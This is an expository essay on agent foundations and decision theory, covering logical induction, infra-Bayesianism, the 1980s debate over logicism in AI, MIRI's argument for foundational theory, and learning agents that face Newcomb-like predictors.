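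They also proved that such markets exist for any computable deductive process. Their algorithm gives every efficient trader limited budgets, so that none can run up unlimited debts, and combines the traders into one. Each day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Because trades vary continuously with prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use.

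The criterion also implies, among other results, that the price of each sentence converges and that the final prices form a consistent set of probabilities. If a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, its final price is strictly between $0 and $1. The market's probability for claims that a remote digit of π is 7 approaches 10% if no efficient trader can find a pattern in those digits.

The criterion also settles a puzzle about self-reference, posed by the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below $0.50". A low price makes the sentence true, so the price should be high, but a high price makes it false, so the price should be low. As n grows, the day-n price of the nth such sentence approaches $0.50, where small differences in price decide whether the sentence is true and no efficient trader can exploit them.

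Hanks and McDermott complained that people used circumscription only to confirm conclusions they already wanted. Logical induction does much better on this point, because its criterion has the right consequences for digits of π and for self-reference without being defined in terms of either.

The guarantees apply only in the long run, however. A market that satisfies the criterion could price every sentence on the list at $0.50 for the first billion days. Unlike Brandano's theorem, which covers each story separately, these theorems imply nothing about any single sentence on a particular day.

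### Why the market cannot choose an action

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and uses a logical inductor to estimate what it would get for taking the ten. The agent needs a conditional price, which is the probability of each payoff given that it takes the ten. If this price is wrong, a trader can bet against it, but the bet is called off on days when the agent doesn't take the ten.

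If the agent believes the ten yields nothing, it takes the five and every such bet is called off. No trader can make money from the agent's mistake, so the market can satisfy the criterion while the agent keeps taking the five.

Exploring helps only if the agent does it often enough. Suppose the chance of taking the ten is 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. Even if the agent goes on forever, the expected number of times it takes the ten is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, which is too few for a trader to build up unlimited profits. If the chance on day n is 1/n instead, the sum grows without limit, and traders can correct the price. But the agent still has the earlier problem that an outcome may depend on whether others expected the exploration.

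Logical induction is a theory of what to believe about mathematics. It does not by itself solve any puzzle about choice, and it does not specify which mathematical facts an updateless agent should ignore.

### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) deals with choice directly. It covers agents that face an endless series of decisions and receive a reward after each one. For each decision, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward. It draws on competing hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a promised reward.

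The agent must meet two conditions. First, in the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may ignore the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

In a repeated five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis always recommends taking the ten and predicts a reward of 10. An agent that usually takes the five and estimates its reward at 5 must still test this hypothesis repeatedly by taking the ten, and it receives 10 every time. It therefore has no grounds for ignoring the hypothesis, so its estimate must rise to 10. Because it may not overestimate its rewards, it must then take the ten nearly always.

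In this argument, the agent finds out what an action leads to by trying it, so it need not work out what would happen if its program did something else, and spurious proofs cannot mislead it. By the same argument, it crosses the bridge in the simplest version of Troll Bridge if Peano arithmetic is consistent, because each test crossing is safe. It can also learn to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem if the predictor predicts its tests as accurately as its other choices. If the troll or the predictor treats tests differently, the test rewards do not show what the agent would get by taking the same action regularly.

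Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that agents of this kind can settle into a wide range of outcomes when they play a game repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

The theory does not cover puzzles about a single choice, such as Bomb. It does not recommend paying in counterfactual mugging, because the agent judges each decision by the reward that follows it.

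### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism from 2020 for agents too small to hold an accurate model of the world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may leave some things open, so it corresponds to a whole set of probability distributions. For example, it might state that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and make no claim about the others. The agent chooses the policy whose expected payoff is highest in the worst case, which for a hypothesis H is

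max over policies π of [min over distributions μ in H of E(U | π, μ)]

where U is the payoff. The hypothesis can be correct without being a complete model of the world, which was one of Emmy's difficulties.

Kosoy and Appel applied this to predictors with a device they called the Nirvana trick. They include one environment for each possible prediction and stipulate that the agent receives an infinite reward if it does something other than what that environment predicts. Since the agent considers only the worst case, it ignores environments in which the prediction is wrong. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

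| Policy | One box predicted, box B full | Two boxes predicted, box B empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. In counterfactual mugging, the same kind of calculation favours paying.

As Kosoy and Appel described, the trick fails if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor is never wrong. In the environment where she predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, box B is empty. The agent never sees the million there, so it cannot prove her wrong and earn the infinite reward. The worst case for an agent that would take only box B is therefore finding it empty. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the agent sometimes sees the million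 in that environment, so the trick works again and the agent leaves the $1,000.

Other theorems concern learning. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) considers repeated choices among options whose outcome distributions are known only to lie within certain sets. For some classes of hypotheses, it gives an algorithm and proves a limit on how far the agent's payoffs fall short of the best it could have guaranteed. But someone still has to supply the theory's description of the predictor, including which predictions depend on the agent's policy.

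### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) extends Hutter's AIXI, which predicts what it will observe, to agents that also predict their own actions. These agents consider hypotheses about the whole universe, including themselves, so they can learn that another player's moves tend to match their own.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, let q be the probability that the other player makes the same move as the agent. If the agent treats its own move as evidence about the other's, cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better if q is greater than 3/4. An exact copy has q = 1, so the agent cooperates with it, as Soares and Fallenstein wanted.

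The theory covers groups of agents that run similar algorithms and start with beliefs broad enough to include the truth about one another. Such beliefs are hard to define because each agent has to predict others that are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues rely on a reflective oracle, an idealized device that no real computer has. It answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and answers at random where any definite answer would be contradictory.

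The theory assumes a method of evaluating counterfactuals, so it does not supply the missing account of them. This kind of reasoning also does not settle puzzles such as XOR blackmail, in which an action is evidence about something it does not influence.

### The closest counterparts to Sandewall's theorems

A range-of-applicability theorem needs a precise class of problems, a definition of the right answers that is independent of the method being tested, and a proof that the method gives those answers throughout the class. The closest match in agent foundations is a small result, Benson-Tilsen's theorem that playing chicken with the universe guarantees the best available payoff. Its class includes the five-and-ten problem but excludes every problem with a predictor. The results on program cooperation by Barasz and colleagues also cover a whole class, but they determine what programs will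 do without identifying a best one.

Logical induction is a deeper result than either of these, and it shows that agent foundations can produce general theorems. But it serves as a range theorem only for beliefs. Bounded inductive rationality serves as one for repeated choices whose rewards the agent can learn by testing. Theorems on reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like settings also concern repeated choices, but many of the puzzles that divided philosophers concern a single choice.

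For problems with predictors, infra-Bayesianism comes closest to giving the kind of information Sandewall wanted, because it identifies a class of problems and explains why cases outside it fail. Its standard of success is the policy that looks best before the agent has observed anything, as in the game trees Demski proposed. Demski's proposal resembles the first two steps of Sandewall's loop, since it would define what a decision problem is and what counts as the right answer before anyone compared theories.

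A theorem that a decision theory finds the best policy in every such tree would be useful to an engineer who accepted the standard, but it would not persuade Schwarz, who rejects it. Sandewall had an easier task because nobody disputed Fred's fate. Researchers in agent foundations could carry out Sandewall's later steps and still disagree about what the intended answers should be.

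## Contact with working AI systems

The logicians wanted to build intelligent machines, and researchers in agent foundations want to make such machines safe, so both groups have had to explain what puzzles about guns and banknotes contribute to engineering. In the 1980s the most damaging attack came from one of the logicians, Drew McDermott. A year after he and Hanks showed that the main nonmonotonic logics could not prove Fred's death, he gave up the programme those logics belonged to.

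### McDermott's case against the logicians

In 1978 Patrick Hayes had proposed that researchers write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". As McDermott tells it, Hayes wanted to study large bodies of knowledge without the constraints of writing a program, and he inspired a small community to try. McDermott called its outlook logicism and reconstructed the argument for it in steps:

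1. An intelligent program needs a great deal of knowledge.
2. The program must represent that knowledge somehow.
3. Researchers can and should write the knowledge down before they write the program.
4. They need a notation with a clear meaning of its own, and logic provides one.

The argument also assumes that much of our reasoning is deduction or close to it, though its supporters seldom stated this premise. In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. McDermott thought that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who finds an empty soda cup can infer how it came to be empty, but the explanation could be wrong. People can rarely prove that their plans will work.

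McDermott considered six defences of logicism and found them all inadequate. One appeals to a metatheory, which is knowledge about how to use the program's other knowledge. For example, a program judging whether a paper clip could serve as a key ring needs facts about the clip's shape, the size of the hole in the key and how far wire bends. The metatheory would select the relevant facts and combine them. McDermott replied that there is nothing to say about metatheories in general and too much to say about any particular one. If a metatheory can intervene in the reasoning in any way its author likes, the author is just writing a program.

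Another defence was that nonmonotonic logic could handle the reasoning that deduction could not. McDermott could cite his own work with Hanks against this, and he also complained that there is no general way to compute what follows in a nonmonotonic logic.

### McCarthy's answer and other replies

John McCarthy went through the six defences in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), which he wrote in October, before the critique appeared in print. He agreed that reasoning about the soda cup involves more than deduction, but thought deduction was still essential to it. He also accepted that even toy worlds still posed serious problems, and that nobody had yet written down what people know separately from how they use it, because nobody had a general enough notation.

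McCarthy described why everyday physical reasoning is hard to formalize. We have no sharp boundary between what we are looking at and the rest of the world. We lack exact measurements and often an exact theory, and we could not do the calculations even if we had both. Physics sometimes allows a precise calculation. If you drop a barometer from a roof and it lands after three seconds, the formula s = ½gt² gives a height of about 44 metres. But you need common sense to choose that formula and to know which interval to time.

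McCarthy replied that his group had already produced two formalisms that gave the right result about Fred, and that the problem was "solved in a few months in a quite general way". He accepted that McDermott might find a problem that would take years, but said the logicians would keep working. He thought they could be beaten only by something much better that "isn't just logic in disguise". He bet that anyone who tried to express general common-sense knowledge in a communicable form would end up reintroducing most of logic.

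McCarthy was right about the story but too optimistic about how widely the repairs would apply. Methods that put changes as late as possible failed on the murder mystery, and methods that minimized causal laws had trouble with indirect effects. Reiter's successor-state axioms came five years later. Still, the first repairs came quickly, which was evidence against McDermott's view that the failure revealed a basic limit of logic.

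McDermott had asked which inferences are deductions. In another set of notes, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, McCarthy asked instead which inferences a machine could usefully carry out by deduction. This makes logicism easier to defend, because a machine might use deduction where a person does not. It also makes the dispute an engineering one, which only working machines can settle.

Doyle (1987), McDermott's former collaborator on nonmonotonic logic, thought McDermott had drawn the wrong lesson. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, he agreed that most reasoning is not deductive, but argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so the agent's aims matter as well as its beliefs. Countless valid conclusions follow from anyone's beliefs, and most are a waste of time to draw. Two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose", depending on what they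 wanted.

Doyle treated a default as a preference for making a certain assumption. Computing with such preferences is much easier than finding out what is consistent with everything the agent believes, so this approach avoids McDermott's complaint about computability. Doyle also wanted to keep the practice of describing a system formally before building it, because a specification makes explicit the author's plans and preferences, which are usually hidden in the program. He proposed specifying what the agent wants and how it plans, as well as what it believes.

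Bobrow and Stefik (1987), two researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, rejected even that practice. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, they argued that McDermott had not gone far enough. They wrote that logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound, but does not help a program find it or choose between two sound ones. They were equally skeptical of the 1970s hope that somebody would find one exceptionally powerful search method. The programs that worked, known as expert systems, relied on specialised knowledge, much of it unpublished rules of thumb.

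To collect such knowledge, Bobrow and Stefik advised building a program early and letting an expert see where it goes wrong. Each mistake reveals something the expert knew but had not thought to mention. They considered writing knowledge down without testing it in use a retreat from scientific method. The shooting story is a small example of their point. Hanks and McDermott did not think to write that waiting leaves a gun loaded, and they learned that this mattered only by working out what followed from their axioms.

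Hewitt (1986) raised a different objection in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, arguing that large bodies of real knowledge contain contradictions. For example, one theory of a nuclear power station may imply that it is safe on a certain day, while another implies that it is not. Deduction is useful within each theory but cannot decide between them, so people have to debate and negotiate. The puzzles of the 1980s could not have revealed this problem, because each rested on a few mutually consistent axioms.

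### Robots as a test

By 1997, when Morgenstern chaired the panel on how to evaluate theories, some logicians were building robots. Murray Shanahan wanted to judge a formalism by how well a robot performed with it, which he called an "acid test". He had published axioms describing how a mobile robot's actions change the world and how the world affects its sensors. Such work also forced researchers to deal with space and shape, which they could ignore in the stories about Fred.

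Hayes admired the work but doubted that it tested the logic. A robot's success also depends on its sensors and on how its parts fit together, so an engineer might improve its performance without changing the logic. A robot with a perfect theory of cups may still drop one because its gripper is slippery. Hayes said that psychologists have the same difficulty testing theories of thinking, because many other factors affect anything they can measure.

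The objection is sound for a single robot but weaker for a comparison. An engineer could install two theories of action in the same robot in turn, give it the same tasks, and attribute any consistent difference in results to the theories. Hayes mentioned the more radical possibility that nobody should expect to separate the logic from the machine that uses it, though he expected most of his readers to reject this idea.

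David Poole thought the panel disagreed because its members wanted different things from a logic. Some wanted a modelling language. Its designer provides a manual, users learn the right way to describe a problem, and leaving something out can have a definite meaning. Others wanted a store of common-sense facts, where the system has to interpret whatever people put in as best it can.

The shooting story is much easier to handle in a modelling language. The manual can state that an action changes only what the user lists, so if the user lists no effects of waiting, the gun stays loaded. Hayes's complaint that the axioms give no information about waiting applies only if we interpret them by logic alone, without such a convention. Hector Geffner told the panel that researchers had solved the most basic problems for modelling languages. He thought the languages were in many cases ready for people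 outside the field, and he had been giving tutorials on them.

Hayes pointed out that few AI researchers had asked for a solution to the frame problem. Those working on language, qualitative physics and industrial planning hardly mentioned it. Shanahan and Reiter disputed his claim that the situation calculus had created the problem, but his observation still shows that most of AI was managing without the logicians' results.

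### What AI used and what it left aside

Poole expected a bigger upheaval. He told the panel that "the revolution is coming" and that researchers would have to throw out much of what they thought they understood when they had to deal explicitly with uncertainty.

A version of Fred's story with probabilities shows how far he was right. Suppose a loaded gun is still loaded after the wait with probability 0.99. A shot from a loaded gun kills with probability 0.95, and a shot from an unloaded gun never does. Then:

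- The probability that Fred dies is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405.
- The probability that he survives is 1 − 0.9405 = 0.0595.
- If we learn that he survived, the probability that the gun had become unloaded is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%.

In the calculation, firing the gun leaves the probability that it was unloaded at 1%, and only learning that Fred survived raises it. Geffner and Pearl had argued for this difference between acting and observing. The calculation therefore does not produce two rival models with no basis for choosing between them.

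Probabilities alone do not solve the frame problem. Somebody still has to state that the gun's condition after the wait depends on its condition before, and on nothing else in the story. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which, the designer gives each variable a small table of its probabilities given the variables it depends on. If every probability in the tables is 0 or 1, they contain the same information as Reiter's successor-state axioms for the story. So moving to probabilities removed the certainty of the old rules but kept the practice of listing, for each fact, what can change it. Geffner had already told the panel that causal default rules were a convenient way to specify a qualitative Bayesian network.

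Learning from data was a greater break with logicism. Engineers train a neural network on examples, and it acquires whatever regularities help it predict them, without anyone writing axioms about guns. This undermines the third step of the argument McDermott attacked, that researchers should write the knowledge down first. But it does not vindicate Bobrow and Stefik, since their programs depended on knowledge that people had extracted from experts.

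McCarthy's bet is harder to settle. Language models can express common-sense knowledge in ordinary sentences, and their makers did not begin by reintroducing logic. But the knowledge inside a model is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read as statements, so it is not in the communicable form he had in mind. Engineers got common sense into a machine another way but lost the ability to inspect it, and MIRI's argument for theory starts from that loss.

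### The case for theory before engineering

In a 2015 blog post, MIRI argued that trial and error would not be enough for a machine more intelligent than people. The post describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using the capacitors that a human designer would have relied on.

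The circuit would have failed in a room without a computer. A simulation would not have exposed the trick unless someone had thought to include radio waves. MIRI concluded that we need to understand how a powerful search works as well as test its results. The experiment is good evidence that tests can miss things, but it does not show which theory would help. The designers needed to know about aerials, and they would not have learned about them from a better account of rational choice.

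MIRI chose its problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the task were far easier. For example, they might have a computer the size of Jupiter and the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, we already know how to write a program that gets a sealed box to output high scores. The program would be a limited version of AIXI that treats each possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It doesn't have to interpret what happens inside a hypothesis.

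A machine meant to make as much diamond as possible receives no score for diamond, so it has to look inside its model of the world, find the carbon atoms and count those bonded to four other carbon atoms. It must also keep the same goal after it discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI did not know how to write such a program even for a Jupiter-sized computer, and took this as a sign that some basic concept was missing.

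Probability theory was MIRI's main precedent. For centuries, people who tried to formalize uncertainty ran into paradoxes. Kolmogorov and others then gave the subject proper foundations, and engineers now use its concepts in many different designs. MIRI conceded that builders of neural networks could probably have got quite far without probability theory, but they would have lacked ways to state their assumptions and to recognise what a system could never learn.

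MIRI also chose formal problems because it wanted to train inexperienced researchers on questions with criteria clear enough for them to tell when an answer was wrong. The five-and-ten problem suits this purpose because anyone can follow the proof that leads the agent to take the smaller bill. Experts disagree about which answer to Newcomb's problem is wrong, so it is unsuitable for this kind of training.

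Critics of this research mostly doubt that its results would ever apply to a real system. Hutter's AIXI, a complete description of an ideal agent, has inspired some machine learning researchers, but it is hard to find a case where anyone used such a description to predict or fix a fault in a working program. An approximation might also lose the properties that made the ideal agent attractive. Few machine learning researchers had taken up the work by 2017, although its unfamiliar style may be part of the reason.

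MIRI's favourite comparison, Claude Shannon's ideal chess player, leaves these doubts in place because chess programmers deliberately approximated Shannon's search tree and so could say which part of the ideal each shortcut replaced. Nobody designs a neural network as an approximation to an ideal embedded agent. A theorist may be able to describe a finished network that way, but the description might not explain how the network works or when it will fail.

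### Four different claims about usefulness

Supporters of the research have made different claims about it. Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed published papers and forum discussions and consulted people who had taken positions. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, they identified four arguments, which critics and supporters often confused with one another.

| Argument | What the research should provide | Is it essential for aligning advanced AI? |
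|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insights that are useful for safety | Not claimed |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agents, with or without a final theory | Yes |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to foresee roughly what any agent will do | Yes |

Rice and Manheim use logical notation to distinguish precise specification from prediction. In their notation, P(x) means that we can understand and predict how the advanced AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one system (∃x P(x)), while prediction requires one that makes it true for every system (∀x P(x)), including those whose makers do not understand them.

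Both need what Rice and Manheim call a precise theory, one that people can build further theories on. They suggest economics as a possible example. A theory of individual choice would be precise if economists could start from individual preferences and use it to explain markets, then inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory may be useful in its original domain, but people cannot build further theories on it.

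The success of neural networks affects the four arguments differently. It weakens the case for precise specification, because a company with a powerful trained system has little reason to start over. Prediction becomes more valuable, since it would cover trained systems, but it is also the most demanding goal. None of the repairs to the decision puzzles comes close to achieving it. Even functional decision theory needs a graph supplied by someone who already understands the situation.

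Deconfusion is harder to confirm or refute. An engineer who has thought about spurious proofs may notice a similar fault in a system that never proves anything, but it would be hard to show that they noticed it because of the puzzle. The evidence so far best supports incidental utility. Wei Dai argued for decision theory on this ground, as a way to understand AI failures caused by flawed decision procedures. Researchers have identified several such flaws, which is useful even if nobody finds the ideal procedure.

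### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI no longer leads this research. In a January 2024 strategy update, it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. It had become very pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time, and wanted governments to halt the development of increasingly general AI systems. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

MIRI's reason was mainly about time, and it did not claim to have discovered that the puzzles were the wrong ones. The precedents in its blog post suggest how long foundational work can take to produce results, since 46 years separate Shannon's paper from the chess computer Deep Blue. A well-conceived programme of that length could still finish too late. The logicians' programme, by contrast, lost ground because other methods did better at the tasks it was meant for.

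Smaller groups and individuals have continued this work. Abram Demski and two co-authors published their study of self-modifying agents in 2025, and Vanessa Kosoy published new theoretical work on predicting sequences in April 2026. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes the mission of one such group, Dovetail, as foundational mathematics that explains the nature of AI agents. It supports that mission but notes that people in the field have not agreed on what kind of subject it is.

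### Mathematics without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tried to explain the method to people who keep asking him which experiments he plans. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems, and it has never occurred to him that he needs an experiment next. He argues that powerful agents do not exist yet and that building one to study would be too dangerous. Present AI models don't help him because they do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand.

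Altair also thinks more data would not remove his confusion. Chemists needed experiments because everyday observation is compatible with many theories of matter. By contrast, he thinks we already know how computation and learning algorithms work but don't understand what follows from that. His example is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without running experiments. Turing had seen people calculate, which gave him enough experience to find the right concept. Altair believes that researchers have comparable experience of agents.

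A long comment on *Agent foundations* disputes nearly all of this. The commenter argues that mathematicians can write down any number of elegant theories, but only a few describe anything real. Computation turned out to have a simple, general definition, but many familiar ideas don't, and nobody knows yet whether agency does. People and current AI models can be studied now, and both behave like agents in some respects but not others. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous machine.

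Another reader replied with cases where thought came before experiment, including information theory and Einstein's reasoning about simultaneity. Most experiments also come to nothing, so failures alone do not discredit a method. The commenter answered that physicists later tested Einstein's ideas, and objected only to theorists who cannot imagine how their ideas could be tested.

Both sides are partly right, because Altair's question has two parts. An experiment cannot refute a theorem about agents that fit a given definition, but whether a particular machine fits that definition is a factual question that mathematics cannot settle. Bobrow and Stefik's warning about armchair theorizing applies to the second part. The logicians had an advantage, since anyone who knows about guns could see that the shooting axioms omitted something, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of machines more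 intelligent than people.

### Learning agents that face a predictor

Some researchers have studied how learning systems behave in the situations the decision puzzles describe. In 2021 James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse published theorems about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, for cases where the rewards depend on the program's own policy. The programs they considered estimate the value of each action from experience and come to prefer the actions with the highest estimates.

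Suppose such a program faces Newcomb's problem over and over, and currently takes one box with probability q. The predictor knows q but cannot foresee each random choice, so she fills box B with probability q. The average rewards are:

- After taking one box: q × $1,000,000
- After taking both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The program finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever q is, so it takes both more often. As q falls, the predictor fills the box less often. The program ends up taking both boxes every time for $1,000, although a program that always took one box would get $1,000,000.

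The result changes if the predictor can foresee each choice, including the random ones. If she is right 99% of the time, the program earns far more on average when it takes one box, so it learns to take one. It would also learn this if it kept each value of q for many rounds and compared the totals, which are q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000. So the same program can appear to follow either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on what the predictor can foresee.

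Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it uses only actions that are best given that the program follows that policy. This is close to the condition that Richard Jeffrey proposed for rational choice. They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that some programs cannot reach it.

A program can fail to settle on a choice. Suppose the predictor puts $10 in whichever of two boxes she expects the program not to pick, and the program nearly always picks the box with the higher estimated value. If it favours the left box, she puts the money in the right one, and the estimate for the left box falls. The program then switches to the right box, she starts putting the money in the left one, and the program switches back. The only stable policy would be to choose each box half the time, which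 a program that nearly always follows its highest estimate does not do.

These theorems describe how certain programs behave, and they do not imply that taking both boxes is rational. A defender of causal decision theory could welcome the first result, and a critic could cite the lost $999,000. Whichever of them is right, an engineer can learn from the theorems that training by reward does not necessarily produce the policy that earns the most, and that whether it does depends on how other agents predict the program. The theorems also apply to a class of programs that people use, which makes them closer to Sandewall's standard than most results about the puzzles.

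Language models can be tested in a different way, by asking them questions. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and put them to models from several companies. Some questions have an answer that every decision theorist would accept, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case. Others ask the model to choose where experts disagree. Without this separation, a model's misunderstanding of a problem could be mistaken for a view about it.

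Oesterheld and colleagues found that attitudes varied a good deal between models, but that each model was fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential decision theory. This does not amount to expert endorsement of the theory, because the models learned from human writing, including the philosophers' papers and the forum discussions, and their makers trained them further in ways that may affect such answers. A model's stated preference may also differ from what it does when it interacts with a copy of itself.

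Such tests can still provide evidence for or against a theory that makes a claim about behaviour. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, the theory of Meulemans and colleagues implies that an agent should cooperate with a player who matches its moves more than three-quarters of the time. A researcher could vary how often the other player matches and see where a trained agent switches between defecting and cooperating. If the agent switched at a different point, or never, the theory would describe that agent poorly. Supporters could still maintain that it describes how an agent ought to choose, just as a logician could maintain that the correct conclusion is that Fred dies, even if a badly built robot concluded otherwise.
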